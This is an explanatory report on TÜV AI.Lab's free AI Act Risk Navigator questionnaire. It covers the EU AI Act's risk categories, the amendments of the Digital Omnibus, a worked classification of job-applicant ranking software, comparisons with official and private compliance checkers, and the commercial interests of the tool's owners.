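# TÜV AI.Lab's AI Act Risk Navigator

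## What is the Risk Navigator, who built it, and what law does it apply?

The AI Act Risk Navigator is a free online questionnaire that helps companies find out which category of the European Union's AI Act their AI system or model falls into. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence and has been in force since 1 August 2024. TÜV AI.Lab, a joint venture of five German testing and certification companies, developed the tool. One of those owners, TÜV SÜD (2025), says in a press release that the Navigator turns the legal text into multiple-choice questions, with references to the provisions behind them, for people without much legal training. TÜV SÜD also cautions in the release that the tool "does not replace a legal evaluation".

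A company's duties under the AI Act depend on the type of system or model and on the company's role in the supply chain, as *New obligations under the AI Act*, a guide by the law firm reuschlaw, explains. A company therefore has to work out its own category, at least initially, before it can know its duties. The technique the software uses is little help with this, because two firms can use much the same method of classifying text, one to filter spam and the other to sort job applications. The firm filtering spam has almost no duties under the Act, while the one sorting applications faces some of its strictest requirements.

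### The categories of the AI Act

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview page for the public, divides AI systems into four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or none. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, according to *Risk levels*, a guide from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. The legislators did most of that weighing in advance and wrote the results down as lists of practices, products and areas of use. A company therefore classifies its system mostly by checking what it is for against those lists, without calculating probability or severity, which makes a multiple-choice questionnaire a plausible format.

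Article 5 prohibits nine practices by the Commission's count, including emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The usual example is social scoring, in which a system analyses how individuals behave and rates them socially or politically. Eight of the prohibitions have applied since February 2025. The ninth has applied since 2 December 2026 and covers AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Abreu Advogados, counts the ninth as two prohibitions, so readers may see different totals for the same law.

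High-risk systems are legal only after a conformity assessment, in which the maker or an outside body checks that the system meets the legal requirements. Article 6 sets out two ways a system can count as high-risk, each with its own annex.

Annex I lists EU product laws, such as those on medical devices, toys and radio equipment. *Prüfung und Zertifizierung von KI in der Praxis* (Weindauer and von Janowski, 2024), a set of TÜV AI.Lab workshop slides, gives two conditions for AI to be high-risk under this annex. The AI system must be such a product or a safety component of one, and the product must need an assessment by an outside body. AI in robot-assisted surgery is one of the Commission's examples. AI inside a regulated product is therefore not automatically high-risk, and the EU clarified and narrowed the term "safety component" in July 2026. Section B of the annex covers cars, aircraft,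 trains and similar products. According to the 2024 slides, AI in those products was high-risk but had no requirements yet, because the EU was expected to set them through later acts.

Annex III classifies systems by area of use, including biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to services such as credit, law enforcement, migration and the courts. Software that sorts CVs for recruiters is a typical case. (The slides' list of areas omits employment, evidently by oversight, because an earlier slide gives HR systems as the example of high risk.) A system in one of these areas can still fall outside the high-risk category under certain exceptions, for instance if it performs only a narrow procedural task.

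Article 50 sets transparency duties, which most summaries call "limited risk". For example, people who write to a customer-service chatbot must be told that it is a machine. The Bundesnetzagentur notes that these duties apply on top of the high-risk requirements where a system meets both descriptions, as a chatbot that interviews and scores job applicants would. The Commission's pyramid of four risk levels is misleading on this point, because it suggests that each system belongs to exactly one level.

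The boundary of the limited-risk category is also less clear than its name suggests. The Bundesnetzagentur includes recommendation algorithms in it. Under Weindauer and von Janowski's simplified test, however, transparency duties depend on whether a system interacts directly with people, generates content or recognises emotions, and an ordinary product recommender in a web shop arguably does none of these.

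All other systems, such as spam filters and assistants that improve the wording of a text, are minimal risk. TÜV SÜD correctly says that this category carries no specific requirements, but Article 4 places a general duty on providers and deployers of systems at every risk level. It concerns AI literacy, roughly the staff's ability to make informed decisions about AI. Article 4 used to require companies to ensure a sufficient level of literacy. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, reduced this duty to taking measures that support literacy.

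General-purpose AI models fall outside the four levels and have their own rules. These models can be used for many tasks, like a large language model on which other companies build chatbots. Weindauer and von Janowski distinguish ordinary models, which providers mainly have to document, from models with "systemic risk", which bring further duties, including monitoring. According to TÜV NORD, another of the lab's owners, a voluntary code of practice gives guidance on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A company that trains a general-purpose model and also sells a chatbot based on it must classify the model and the chatbot system separately.

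### Provider and deployer

A company's duties depend on both the AI system's risk category and the company's role. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and markets it under its own name. A deployer uses the system professionally. If a software company sells a CV-sorting program to a supermarket chain, the software company is the provider and the chain is the deployer. The program is high-risk for both, but their obligations differ.

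The newest prohibition, added by the Digital Omnibus, applies differently to providers and deployers. A provider may not market a system intended to produce non-consensual intimate material, or one that lacks reasonable safeguards when such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible. A deployer breaches the prohibition only by using a system for the purpose of making such material. An advertising agency that makes lawful images with an image generator would therefore not be in breach, even if the provider broke the law by marketing that generator. A questionnaire that covered only the software, and not the user's role, would give the wrong result for either the provider or the agency.

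### Dates and fines

The AI Act applies in stages, and the Digital Omnibus moved the most important ones. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the dates now in force:

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| First eight prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 |
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 |
| Ninth prohibited practice; marking of AI-generated content by certain systems already on the market before August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
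| High-risk systems under Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

The two high-risk dates were originally August 2026 and August 2027. The EU postponed them because the technical standards that providers need and the national arrangements for supervision and conformity assessment were late. Older guides, including the lab's own 2024 slides, still give the original dates. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies against treating the amendment as a broad pause, and the table supports this. In December 2026, a company that discovers it has an Annex III system has about a year to prepare, but a company has no time to prepare if its system turns out to involve a prohibited practice or if it has failed to tell customers they are chatting with a machine.

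The fines also vary by category. Prohibited practices carry the highest maximum, €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to *EU AI Act Effective Dates*, a guide by the compliance software vendor Legiscope. For breaches of the high-risk duties, TÜV SÜD gives a maximum of €15 million or 3%. A company that misclassifies its system can therefore be wrong about its duties, its deadline and the fines it faces.

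### TÜV AI.Lab

TÜV is short for *Technischer Überwachungsverein*, "technical inspection association". The oldest of these bodies grew out of steam boiler inspection. TÜV SÜD dates its founding to 1866 and now has around 30,000 employees in about 50 countries. Most Germans know the name from the roadworthiness test their cars must pass every two years. The companies also pelt solar panels with hailstones and drive over charging cables for electric cars, according to *KI macht Fehler. Wie der TÜV sie daran hindern will* (Jürgens, 2026), an article in the weekly *Die Zeit*. The AI Act's high-risk rules extend this kind of product testing to software, and for products on the Annex I route, the definition of high-risk includes a requirement for outside assessment.

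TÜV SÜD, TÜV Rheinland, TÜV NORD, TÜV Hessen and TÜV Thüringen founded TÜV AI.Lab in October 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act. The lab's stated aims are to translate the legal requirements for AI into practice and to make Europe "a hotspot for safe and trustworthy AI". It develops measurable criteria for conformity and methods for testing AI systems, and contributes to technical standards. Companies can use the Navigator, a modest by-product of this work, to check whether the rules that require testing might apply to them, but the tool does no testing itself.

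Franziska Weindauer is the lab's chief executive. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's short profile, *Franziska Weindauer*, she has also advised a member of the European Parliament, headed the policy team at the digital industry association Bitkom and worked on digital policy as a senior adviser in Germany's Federal Chancellery. Alexander von Janowski, who presented the 2024 slides with her, manages AI certification. Both appear in EUSAiR's *TÜV AI.Lab GmbH*, the lab's partner page in an EU project. The lab contributes work on operational requirements and compliance standards to that project. The lab and the TÜV association have also published a white paper, TÜV-Verband's *Frontier-KI sicher gestalten*, which calls for independent testing of the most advanced AI models and a binding international safety framework.

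The owners call the lab an "independent joint venture", meaning a separate company with its own management. It is still tied to the testing business, since its five owners sell AI-related services. Nothing published about the Navigator indicates that this commercial interest has shaped its questions, but the descriptions of the tool quoted so far come from companies with a stake in it.

### From announcement to release

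The first public mention of the tool dates from 31 July 2024, the day before the AI Act entered into force. A German data security news site reported on a statement by the TÜV association, which lobbies for the TÜV companies. According to the headline, collected under *Artikel mit Schlagwort ‘TÜV’*, the lab "offers" an AI compliance check, but according to the text, the lab was developing a free online tool for risk classification. The headline alone is therefore poor evidence that anyone could use the tool that day.

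On 19 September 2024, Weindauer and von Janowski ran a workshop where smaller companies practised classifying AI systems. Their slides included a one-page decision tree, described as a simple heuristic that omitted some exceptions, but did not mention the Navigator. A finished questionnaire would have suited the exercise, so its absence suggests that the tool may not yet have been public, though the presenters may just have preferred to work on paper.

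Researchers who cited the site reported accessing it on 12 January 2025, so it was live by then. Neither the July report nor TÜV SÜD's later publicity contains a launch date, so the launch can only be placed between 31 July 2024 and 12 January 2025. The site may have launched in the later part of that period, since the September slides don't mention it.

TÜV SÜD announced the Navigator in a press release on 10 September 2025, at an address under its own brand. The questionnaire had already been online for at least eight months, but the release doesn't mention this and is easily mistaken for the launch announcement. It credits TÜV AI.Lab with developing the tool and also gives the lab's own address for it. Another TÜV SÜD release, which is undated, calls it a tool "from TÜV SÜD and TÜV AI.Lab" and says it offers "initial guidance" on classification. Neither release describes any difference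 between the versions at the two addresses.

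## How does the tool get from a company's answers to a risk category?

The Navigator's multiple-choice questions come with explanations and references to the law, according to TÜV SÜD. Companies should be able to see from the result "whether and how they are affected" by the Act and which requirements apply to them.

The tool is also meant to have a "high degree of legal accuracy". This is hard to achieve with questions for non-lawyers when a legal term is narrower than its everyday meaning, as happens several times in the rules on high-risk systems. That difficulty is a good reason for TÜV SÜD's disclaimer about legal evaluation.

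TÜV SÜD's release does not list the questions, give their order or explain how the software combines the answers. But the AI Act limits the possibilities, because many of its provisions depend on the answer to an earlier question. Any tool that applies the law correctly has to cover the steps below in some form. They follow the Act as amended in July 2026. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the amended text with the changes marked.

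The main aid to interpretation is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). According to the Commission's page for companies, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, the Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, more than three months after the deadline in Article 6, and took comments until 23 July. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

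### Scope and definition

A company first has to establish whether the Act applies to it. Article 2 covers providers, wherever they are based, that put AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, and deployers located in the EU. It also covers providers and deployers elsewhere if the output of their system is used in the EU. A Canadian firm that uses AI to screen CVs for a Spanish employer therefore has to continue with the questionnaire.

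The Act exempts systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, systems built solely for scientific research, and most testing before a product launch. Private individuals have no deployer duties when they use AI for personal purposes. Free and open-source systems are also exempt, unless they are high-risk or fall under the prohibitions or the transparency duties. Their developers can only find out whether they are exempt by answering all the other questions, so a questionnaire should not let them leave at the start.

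The next question is whether the software is an AI system. Article 3 defines one as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The European Commission points out that some automated decision-making falls outside this definition. For example, a spreadsheet formula that rejects every applicant without a driving licence makes decisions but arguably doesn't infer how to make them.

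General-purpose AI models need a separate set of questions. Article 3 defines them as models that display significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into other systems. The question about the company's role can also have two answers. A company that develops an AI system for its own staff is usually both provider and deployer, because under the Act, supplying a system for one's own use counts as putting it into service.

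### Prohibited practices

If a system meets all the conditions of a prohibition, the company does not need to ask whether it is also high-risk. These conditions are more detailed than the prohibitions' short names suggest. Social scoring, for instance, is illegal only if the score leads to unfavourable treatment in an unrelated context, or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate.

A tool needs at least three questions to classify an emotion recognition system: what the system infers, where it is used, and why. The AI Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical and safety purposes. A system outside the ban may still be high-risk, because Annex III also covers emotion recognition. The European Commission expects most systems that avoid a prohibition through an exception to be high-risk.

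### The Annex I route

For AI in regulated products, the company has to check the two Annex I conditions, on safety components and on outside assessment. The Digital Omnibus added three rules that affect the answers:

- AI that serves only purposes such as user assistance, performance optimisation, convenience or quality control, with no bearing on safety, is not a safety component.
- It becomes a safety component after all if its failure would endanger health and safety.
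- An outside assessment does not count if the product needs it solely because of other risks, such as radio interference that does not affect health or safety.

Software that shortens waiting times for a lift would normally fall under the first rule. If a fault in the same software could open the doors between floors, the second rule would apply.

The tool must also separate the two sections of Annex I, because under Article 2 most of the Act does not apply directly to AI in Section B products. The Digital Omnibus moved machinery into Section B, so this step had to be revised in any questionnaire from before July 2026, including the Navigator.

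### The Annex III route and its exceptions

Annex III names eight areas, but a system is only high-risk if it matches one of the specific uses listed under them. Employment is one of these areas, but the European Commission places a program that helps job seekers adapt their CVs to a vacancy outside the annex, because the candidate controls it and it plays no part in the employer's selection.

The risk category depends on the system's intended purpose, which the provider sets through its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. Providers cannot avoid the high-risk category just by leaving a use unmentioned. If a provider markets a general-purpose assistant as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission treats those uses as part of the intended purpose. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the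 advertising promotes it. Having a person review the system's output does not take it out of Annex III either.

A system that matches a listed use may still qualify for one of four exceptions in Article 6(3). The European Commission gives examples for each:

| The system's task | Can be exempt | Not exempt |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling documents as more or less useful for a decision |
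| Improving the result of a completed human activity | Flagging contradictions in finished work | Proposing a substantially different solution |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them | Finding inconsistencies in a teacher's grading | Deriving criteria from old decisions and proposing a new assessment |
| Preparing for an assessment | Giving a benefits official the relevant legal provisions | Recommending a decision on a particular claim |

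A system needs to meet only one exception, and in the Commission's reading the provider does not also have to show that it poses no significant risk. The rule is still harder to reduce to tick boxes than it looks, because the Commission wants providers to read the exceptions narrowly and to ask whether the output materially influences a decision. An untrained user could easily regard the scoring of application forms as a "narrow procedural task", although the scoring rules that exception out, so the explanatory notes matter more here than anywhere else in the questionnaire.

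None of the exceptions applies if the system profiles people. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work, health, reliability or behaviour. Simply grouping people by age or height is not necessarily profiling. In the Commission's example, a system that looks for deviations from a company's usual hiring decisions could qualify for the third exception, but if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, it profiles them and is high-risk. A tool could sensibly ask about profiling first, since a "yes" makes the questions about exceptions unnecessary.

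Providers also cannot avoid the rules by splitting a system into harmless modules. If several components, including AI agents that work together, jointly have a material influence on a decision about a person, the Commission treats them as one system.

A provider that relies on an exception must still document its reasoning before marketing the system and register the system in an EU database. Neither duty applies to systems that were never within Annex III. A questionnaire that returned "minimal risk" in both cases would omit these duties for providers that rely on an exception.

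### Transparency duties

Article 50 sets separate duties for providers and deployers. Providers must ensure that people know they are interacting with AI, unless this is obvious, and must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format. Deployers must inform people exposed to emotion recognition or biometric categorisation, and must disclose deepfakes and certain AI-generated texts on matters of public interest. The Commission issued guidelines on these duties on 20 July 2026 (Piñeiro, 2026, *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*), 13 days before the duties began to apply.

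A tool has to show these questions to every user, including those whose system is already high-risk, because both sets of rules can apply together under Article 50(6). The two sets deal with separate problems. For example, a job applicant may know that she is chatting with a machine, but it may still rank her unfairly. Emotion recognition is the clearest case of overlap, because the Act lists it both in Annex III and among the uses that deployers must disclose.

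### The decision tree of September 2024

The decision tree from Weindauer and von Janowski's workshop reduces this sequence to a few questions. It is a teaching aid, and nothing in the slides connects it to the Navigator's code, but it shows how the lab's staff simplified the law for smaller companies at the time.

The tree covers only systems that are not prohibited, so users have to deal with Article 5 beforehand. Its boxes and labels suggest the following route:

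1. Is the area of use in Annex I or Annex III? If not, go to question 4.
2. If it is in Annex I, which section? Section A leads to "high-risk" with outside testing and strict requirements. Section B leads to "high-risk" with no requirements "currently".
3. If it is in Annex III, does the system have an "assistance function"? If not, it is high-risk, with internal testing and strict requirements. If it does, the user presumably goes on to question 4.
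4. Does the system interact directly with people, generate data such as text without review, or recognise emotions? If so, it is limited risk and has transparency duties. If not, it is minimal risk.

The presenters warn that their heuristic leaves out some exceptions, such as law enforcement, but it has other gaps too. It reduces the four exceptions in Article 6(3) to an "assistance function". Other slides list all four but leave out the profiling rule, which is a serious omission because profiling can turn an exempt system into a high-risk one. The exercise also used the list of Annex III areas that omits employment.

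The fourth question has a smaller inaccuracy. Human review can exempt a deployer from disclosing that a text on a matter of public interest is AI-generated, if someone also takes editorial responsibility for the text, but it does not exempt the provider of the text generator from marking the output. The slides also still list machinery under Section A, which was correct in 2024.

### Worked example: ranking job applicants

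Suppose a German software company sells a system that ranks job applicants by suitability and answers their questions through a chatbot. The table compares this system with a version that only converts CVs into a standard format. The answers in the table come from the Act and the draft guidelines, not from running the Navigator.

| Question | Ranks applicants and chats with them | Only converts CVs |
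|---|---|---|
| Does the Act apply? | Yes | Yes |
| Is it an AI system? | Yes | Yes, if it infers how to structure the text |
| Is the practice prohibited? | No | No |
| Is it high-risk under Annex I? | No | No |
| Does it match a use in Annex III? | Yes, recruitment | Yes, recruitment |
| Could one of the four exceptions apply? | No | Yes |
| Does it profile people? | Yes | No |
| Are there transparency duties? | Yes | No |
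| **Result** | **High-risk, with transparency duties** | **Not high-risk, but documentation and registration required** |

The ranking system clearly passes the first two steps because it is sold in the EU and infers applicants' suitability from their CVs. It is not prohibited as described. If the chatbot also inferred applicants' nervousness from their typing rhythm, the ban on inferring emotions in the workplace could apply. The ranking system has no connection with a product in Annex I.

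Annex III explicitly covers AI for filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. For a very similar product, the European Commission considers the scores a primary input for the recruiter's decision, even when recruiters are free to override them. It therefore rejects the argument, which the software company might also make, that the ranking only prepares for that decision. The profiling rule leads to the same result, because the system uses personal data to assess how well people would do a job.

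The chatbot adds transparency duties. The provider must make sure applicants know they are talking to a machine, and must mark the text the chatbot generates. These duties already apply, so a company whose result showed only "high-risk" might wrongly think it had until December 2027 to act.

For the CV converter, the answer on Annex III stays the same because the system still processes job applications, but it may qualify for an exception. The Commission regards converting file formats as a preparatory task if the system attaches no weight to the content. It also exempts a system that organises information from CVs in a searchable database, though in the draft it calls this task "narrow procedural" and then cites the provision on preparatory tasks. Either exception would be enough, but the provider has to record which one it relies on and why.

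The converter does not profile anyone, so the exception applies and the result changes from high-risk to not high-risk. The transparency duties no longer apply because there is no chatbot and reformatting does not substantially alter the text. If the company kept the chatbot to collect the CVs, it would still have to tell applicants that they were dealing with AI. A converter that followed only fixed rules might not be an AI system, and then the company would have nothing to register.

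The converter would lose the exemption if the company sold it as one module of a package that then ranked the applicants, because the Commission would assess the whole package, which would be a high-risk system.

The 2024 tree could give different results for the original ranking system. A workshop participant who relied on the incomplete list of areas would answer "no" to the first question and end at limited risk because of the chatbot. One who knew that employment belonged on the list might still decide that the system only assists recruiters, and reach the same wrong result. A participant who answered both questions correctly would reach "high-risk", but that box does not mention the transparency duties. The presenters could correct such mistakes on the spot, but a company filling in an online questionnaire alone has only the notes beside the questions.

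## How has the tool been received, and how does it compare with the alternatives?

The Navigator has attracted very little public comment outside the TÜV companies. TÜV SÜD promotes it and a group of researchers cites it, but there appear to be no published usage figures, user reviews or detailed criticism. Public bodies that recommend a checker tend to choose the official ones, which came later.

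### Who has recommended or cited it

TÜV SÜD part-owns the lab, so its two releases promoting the tool are not independent approval. Neither release includes a number of users.

The clearest independent mention of the Navigator is in *Self-Service or Not?* (2025) by Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, who work at Siemens and the Technical University of Munich. They list it among several recent classification tools, which they take as a sign that companies want practical help with the AI Act. They built a separate questionnaire for their own study and did not test the Navigator, so their citation is evidence that specialists had noticed it, but not that its results are correct. They also knew of no systematic analysis of how well such tools work.

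There is better evidence that companies wanted guidance on the AI Act. In Bitkom's *Praxishilfe* (2024), a press release from the German digital industry association, 69% of companies said they needed help with it. Legal uncertainty was an obstacle to using AI for 40% of companies in Germany, and for 68% of those already using AI. The survey does not show that companies wanted any particular tool.

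Public bodies have recommended the European Commission's Compliance Checker and the platform it belongs to. The Czech Telecommunication Office, the country's telecoms regulator, points companies to the checker in *Calculator*. The Luxembourg Chamber of Commerce told its members about the wider platform in *The European Commission launches the AI Act Service Desk*. DIHK, the umbrella organisation of Germany's chambers of commerce and industry, advises companies to write AI guidelines, checklists and lists of approved uses, but names no online checker in *How to Determine Practically Which AI Systems Are Usable for Which Purpose?*.

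Press coverage shows a similar pattern. heise online's *Federal Network Agency launches AI helpdesk to better advise companies on usage* covered the German regulator's tool on the day a federal minister presented it. The only known press coverage of the Navigator is the July 2024 report, which was based on a statement by the TÜV association. None of this counts against the Navigator's quality, since public bodies have reason to prefer official tools and a minister's appearance is news.

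### The main alternatives

At least four other free tools do much the same job:

| Tool | Operator | Launch | Coverage | Result | Legal standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act Risk Navigator | TÜV AI.Lab | Between July 2024 and January 2025 | AI systems and models | Risk category and requirements | No substitute for a legal evaluation |
| Online tool with guide | Bitkom | 30 October 2024 | Whether the Act applies, and the duties that follow | Measures the company may have to take | Private guidance, not binding |
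| Compliance Compass | Bundesnetzagentur | 3 July 2025 | Scope, definition of AI, prohibitions, high risk, transparency | Which of these rules apply | Not binding, and the agency accepts no liability |
| Compliance Checker | European Commission | 8 October 2025 | AI systems and general-purpose models, by role | Relevant articles, with summaries | Neither legal advice nor an official position |
| Compliance Checker | Future of Life Institute | Before October 2025 | AI systems and general-purpose models, by role | List of obligations | Private guidance, not binding |

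The last two tools are easy to confuse because they share the name "EU AI Act Compliance Checker". The checker from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI, is unofficial. The law firm DDG notes that unofficial tools have no binding legal authority, though in-house lawyers and compliance officers use them to prepare before consulting a specialist.

In the first half of 2025, German companies could use the Navigator and Bitkom's tool, but there was no official German or EU checker. In July, the Bundesnetzagentur (2025) launched an official checker, the Compliance Compass, as part of a new help desk, mainly for small and medium-sized companies and start-ups. TÜV SÜD announced its version of the Navigator two months later.

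**The Compliance Compass** is probably the closest equivalent. *Die Risikoklassifizierung nach der KI-Verordnung* (Williams, Grunenberg et al., 2025), a set of the agency's slides, promises a result in under 15 minutes. Users can run the whole check or only one part, such as whether their software is an AI system. Each question comes with a short description and a reference to the relevant article, so the Navigator is not the only tool with legal references. The agency promised regular updates as interpretations of the law develop, whereas TÜV SÜD mentions no updates in its publicity for the Navigator.

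The slides list questions on Articles 2, 3, 5, 6 and 50 but none on the separate rules for general-purpose models, so a company that trains its own large language model would need another tool. However, TÜV SÜD says the Navigator classifies models as well as systems, which would be an advantage for such a company.

The agency behind the Compass was already preparing for a central role in enforcing the Act in Germany, but the tool's result does not bind the agency. The law firm Härting writes in *The Service Desk of the Federal Network Agency* that the Compass can help in clear-cut cases but is unsuitable for complex or borderline ones. Companies with remaining questions can contact the agency directly, an option that no private tool can match.

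**Bitkom's tool** is the most useful of these for a company that wants to know what to do after classification. Its guide covers the definition of an AI system, scope and risk category, then sets out the requirements for each role. For providers, it also explains how to demonstrate conformity and which duties continue afterwards. The guide deals mainly with systems built for a specific purpose and more briefly with general-purpose models. Bitkom published it in October 2024, so anyone using it now should check whether the edition includes the July 2026 amendments.

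**The Commission's Compliance Checker** is part of an information platform that the Act itself requires. As RPC's *EU Commission advances AI Act rollout with new Service Desk* explains, the Commission released the platform's main parts well before the relevant article took effect in August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission launches AI Act Service Desk and Single Information Platform* (2025), the platform started in English, French and German, with all 24 official EU languages due in early 2026. But the page for the European Commission's *EU AI Act Compliance Checker* describes the checker as a beta version available only in English. For a small German company without English-speaking legal staff, that is a good reason to start with the Compass, which is in German.

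### A law firm's test of the Commission's checker

Lawyers have tried out the Commission's tool, and the most detailed account is ZwillGen's *The EU's AI Act Compliance Checker & Explorer* (2025), which the law firm updated in March 2026. There is no comparable published test of the Navigator.

ZwillGen found that the checker works well for people who already understand their AI system in some detail. It takes them through clear steps to a definite outcome, with a summary of the main points and links to the articles that probably apply. Some pop-up notes also contain new examples, such as a note that scraping voice samples is permitted.

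The checker caused problems for users who were unsure about the basics, because it asks them to state whether they are a provider or a deployer, and whether they have a general-purpose model or a system. In ZwillGen's experience, clients most need help with these questions. A company that adapts another firm's model and sells the result under its own name may not know which role to choose, and the rest of the check depends on that choice.

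The question on the definition of AI caused a different problem. It lists five elements of the legal definition, and when the tester ticked only three, the checker treated the software as outside the Act. The list follows the wording of the law, but a non-lawyer may not know how much autonomy is enough to tick that box. A cautious user would tick it and take on duties that may not apply, but leaving it blank could place the software outside the Act. Most of the explanatory notes repeat the official text, so they do little to help a user who doesn't understand it.

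ZwillGen also wanted more practical advice after the result, such as what evidence to collect and which teams to involve. The firm recommends the checker as "a starting review, not a decision engine". Reed Smith is more enthusiastic, calling it a really helpful starting point in *Get your AI Act together*, but does not expect it to make any key decisions either.

These findings do not apply directly to the Navigator, because its questions and notes may be better or worse. They do suggest that a prospective user should check whether the notes explain how to tell a provider from a deployer, with examples of difficult cases. If so, the Navigator improves on the Commission's tool where ZwillGen found that tool weakest. Notes that only cite the legal text would leave the Navigator with the same problem.

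### The commercial interest of the TÜV companies

In the release announcing its version of the Navigator, TÜV SÜD also advertises AI training, quality and risk assessments, and certification under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation.

TÜV SÜD links the tool more closely to paid work in an undated release, which is mainly about a service called an Attestation of Conformity but also recommends the free Navigator further down. For the attestation, TÜV SÜD reviews a manufacturer's technical documentation and confirms that the product meets some or all of the Act's general technical requirements. The attestation is voluntary, and it does not replace the manufacturer's own declaration of conformity or allow the manufacturer to use the CE mark, the label for products that meet EU rules.

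A manufacturer has much more reason to buy an attestation if its result is "high-risk" than if it is "minimal risk", so the owners stand to gain if the questionnaire leans towards "high-risk" in doubtful cases. Such a bias could be unintentional. People who work in product testing may sincerely prefer caution, and one broadly worded question about safety components would be enough to change the result.

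How much the owners would gain from a high-risk result depends on whether the system falls under Annex III or Annex I. Under Annex III, most providers carry out the conformity assessment themselves. The 2024 slides by Weindauer and von Janowski show outside testing as a possibility only for law enforcement, migration and biometric systems. A recruitment software company with a high-risk result therefore has no obligation to hire a TÜV company, though it may want help. Under Annex I, a lift manufacturer with a high-risk result already needs a testing body for the lift itself, and the AI requirements are added to that assessment.

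TÜV SÜD blurs this distinction in its release on the attestation by saying that AI products "in higher risk classes" must have their conformity verified by a notified body, an officially designated outside assessor. If this is meant to cover high-risk AI in general, it is wrong for most of Annex III. The claim appears in advertising and not in the Navigator, but an error of this sort would bring a testing company customers who do not need its assessment.

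The owners can also earn money from low-risk results. TÜV SÜD sells a voluntary test mark for AI that falls outside the strict requirements, and its first uses include automatic sliding doors and warehouse robots. This weakens the claim that the company profits only when a system is high-risk. Because the Navigator can lead to a sale whatever the result, the owners have a good reason to offer it for free but no resulting reason to distort its answers.

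Several other providers of free checkers are in a similar position. The law firm Hogan Lovells offers contact with its lawyers alongside its *AI Act Applicability Assessment Tool*, and another firm runs CAILEE, a classification tool presented in JUN Legal's *Which risk category does your AI fall into?*. Bitkom arguably has the opposite interest. It represents digital companies, which generally benefit from fewer obligations, and it called for rules with little bureaucracy when it launched its tool. A company that gets the same answer from the Navigator and Bitkom's tool can worry less about either operator's interests.

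The TÜV companies' experience is also a reason to trust a testing organisation with this task. The Annex I questions require knowing when a lift, a toy or a medical device needs outside assessment, and the companies deal with such questions every day. That experience is less relevant to Annex III, where a typical problem is whether software materially influences a hiring decision.

The references to the legal text also offer some protection, because users can check a question against the provision behind it. This works best for catching plain misstatements. It works less well when a question relies on a broad reading of an ambiguous term, and if the questionnaire omits an exception, users have no reference to it. References can also be out of date. TÜV SÜD's release on the low-risk test mark, for example, cites Article 69 for voluntary commitments, as numbered in the original draft, but they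 are in Article 95 of the final Act.

Checking the result against the Compass or the Commission's checker is a stronger safeguard and is free. If the tools disagree, the summaries and examples on the Commission's page about its draft guidelines can help. A disagreement would not by itself prove bias, since one operator may have updated its questions for the July 2026 amendments before the other.

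There is no published evidence that the Navigator's results are skewed. The lab's 2024 decision tree has errors in both directions. Its "assistance function" question can wrongly clear a high-risk system, which would lose the lab's owners business. It also classifies AI in Annex I, Section A products as high-risk and requiring outside testing, without asking whether the AI is a safety component. Neither error is strong evidence about the finished questionnaire. Nobody appears to have published a direct test, which would involve entering a few dozen systems with well-established classifications into the Navigator and the official tools, then checking whether the Navigator's mistakes fall mostly on the high-risk side.

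## How far can a company rely on its own classification?

A company can probably trust a careful self-classification if its system is simple and has one clear purpose. It has less reason to trust one if the system is part of a regulated product, serves several purposes or avoids the high-risk category only through an exception. The evidence comes from other questionnaires and automated classifiers, because nobody appears to have published a test of the Navigator.

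### Tests of similar questionnaires

Schnitzer and colleagues tested their own online questionnaire on employees of one large company. Two legal experts checked the questions, which covered much the same steps as the law, from scope to transparency duties. In the first round, 11 employees each classified an AI system from their own work while at least two researchers watched. One system looked for fights in video from trains, and another answered staff questions about cybersecurity. In the second round, 67 employees used the questionnaire alone, and the researchers tracked which help texts they opened.

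Ten of the 11 observed employees answered a follow-up survey, and half of them felt confident about classifying a system this way on their own. In the second round, 21 of the 67 participants had difficulty with particular questions, and nine of those 21 named the question of whether another EU product law covers the system and requires an outside assessment. Annex I lists about 20 such laws, each with its own definitions and procedures, and the researchers think few practitioners can be expected to know them in that detail.

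Confident answers were not always correct. The AI Act defines "safety component" differently from some of the product laws in Annex I, including the one on machinery. An engineer with years of experience in machinery law may therefore apply the familiar definition and misclassify a system without noticing.

Several participants made a different mistake on the questions about prohibited practices, considering how someone might misuse their system instead of its intended use. With the train system, for example, a user might imagine an operator tracking individual passengers and tick a prohibition, although the product only detects fights. The researchers blame the wording of Article 5, which describes actions and their outcomes, while Article 6 describes types of system.

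Schnitzer and colleagues saw several misclassifications and show where users go wrong, but they give no accuracy rate. They also warn that unsure users may just pick an answer and continue. The result then looks as definite as any other. Participants liked having a text box for justifying their answers, and it at least leaves a record of the doubtful ones.

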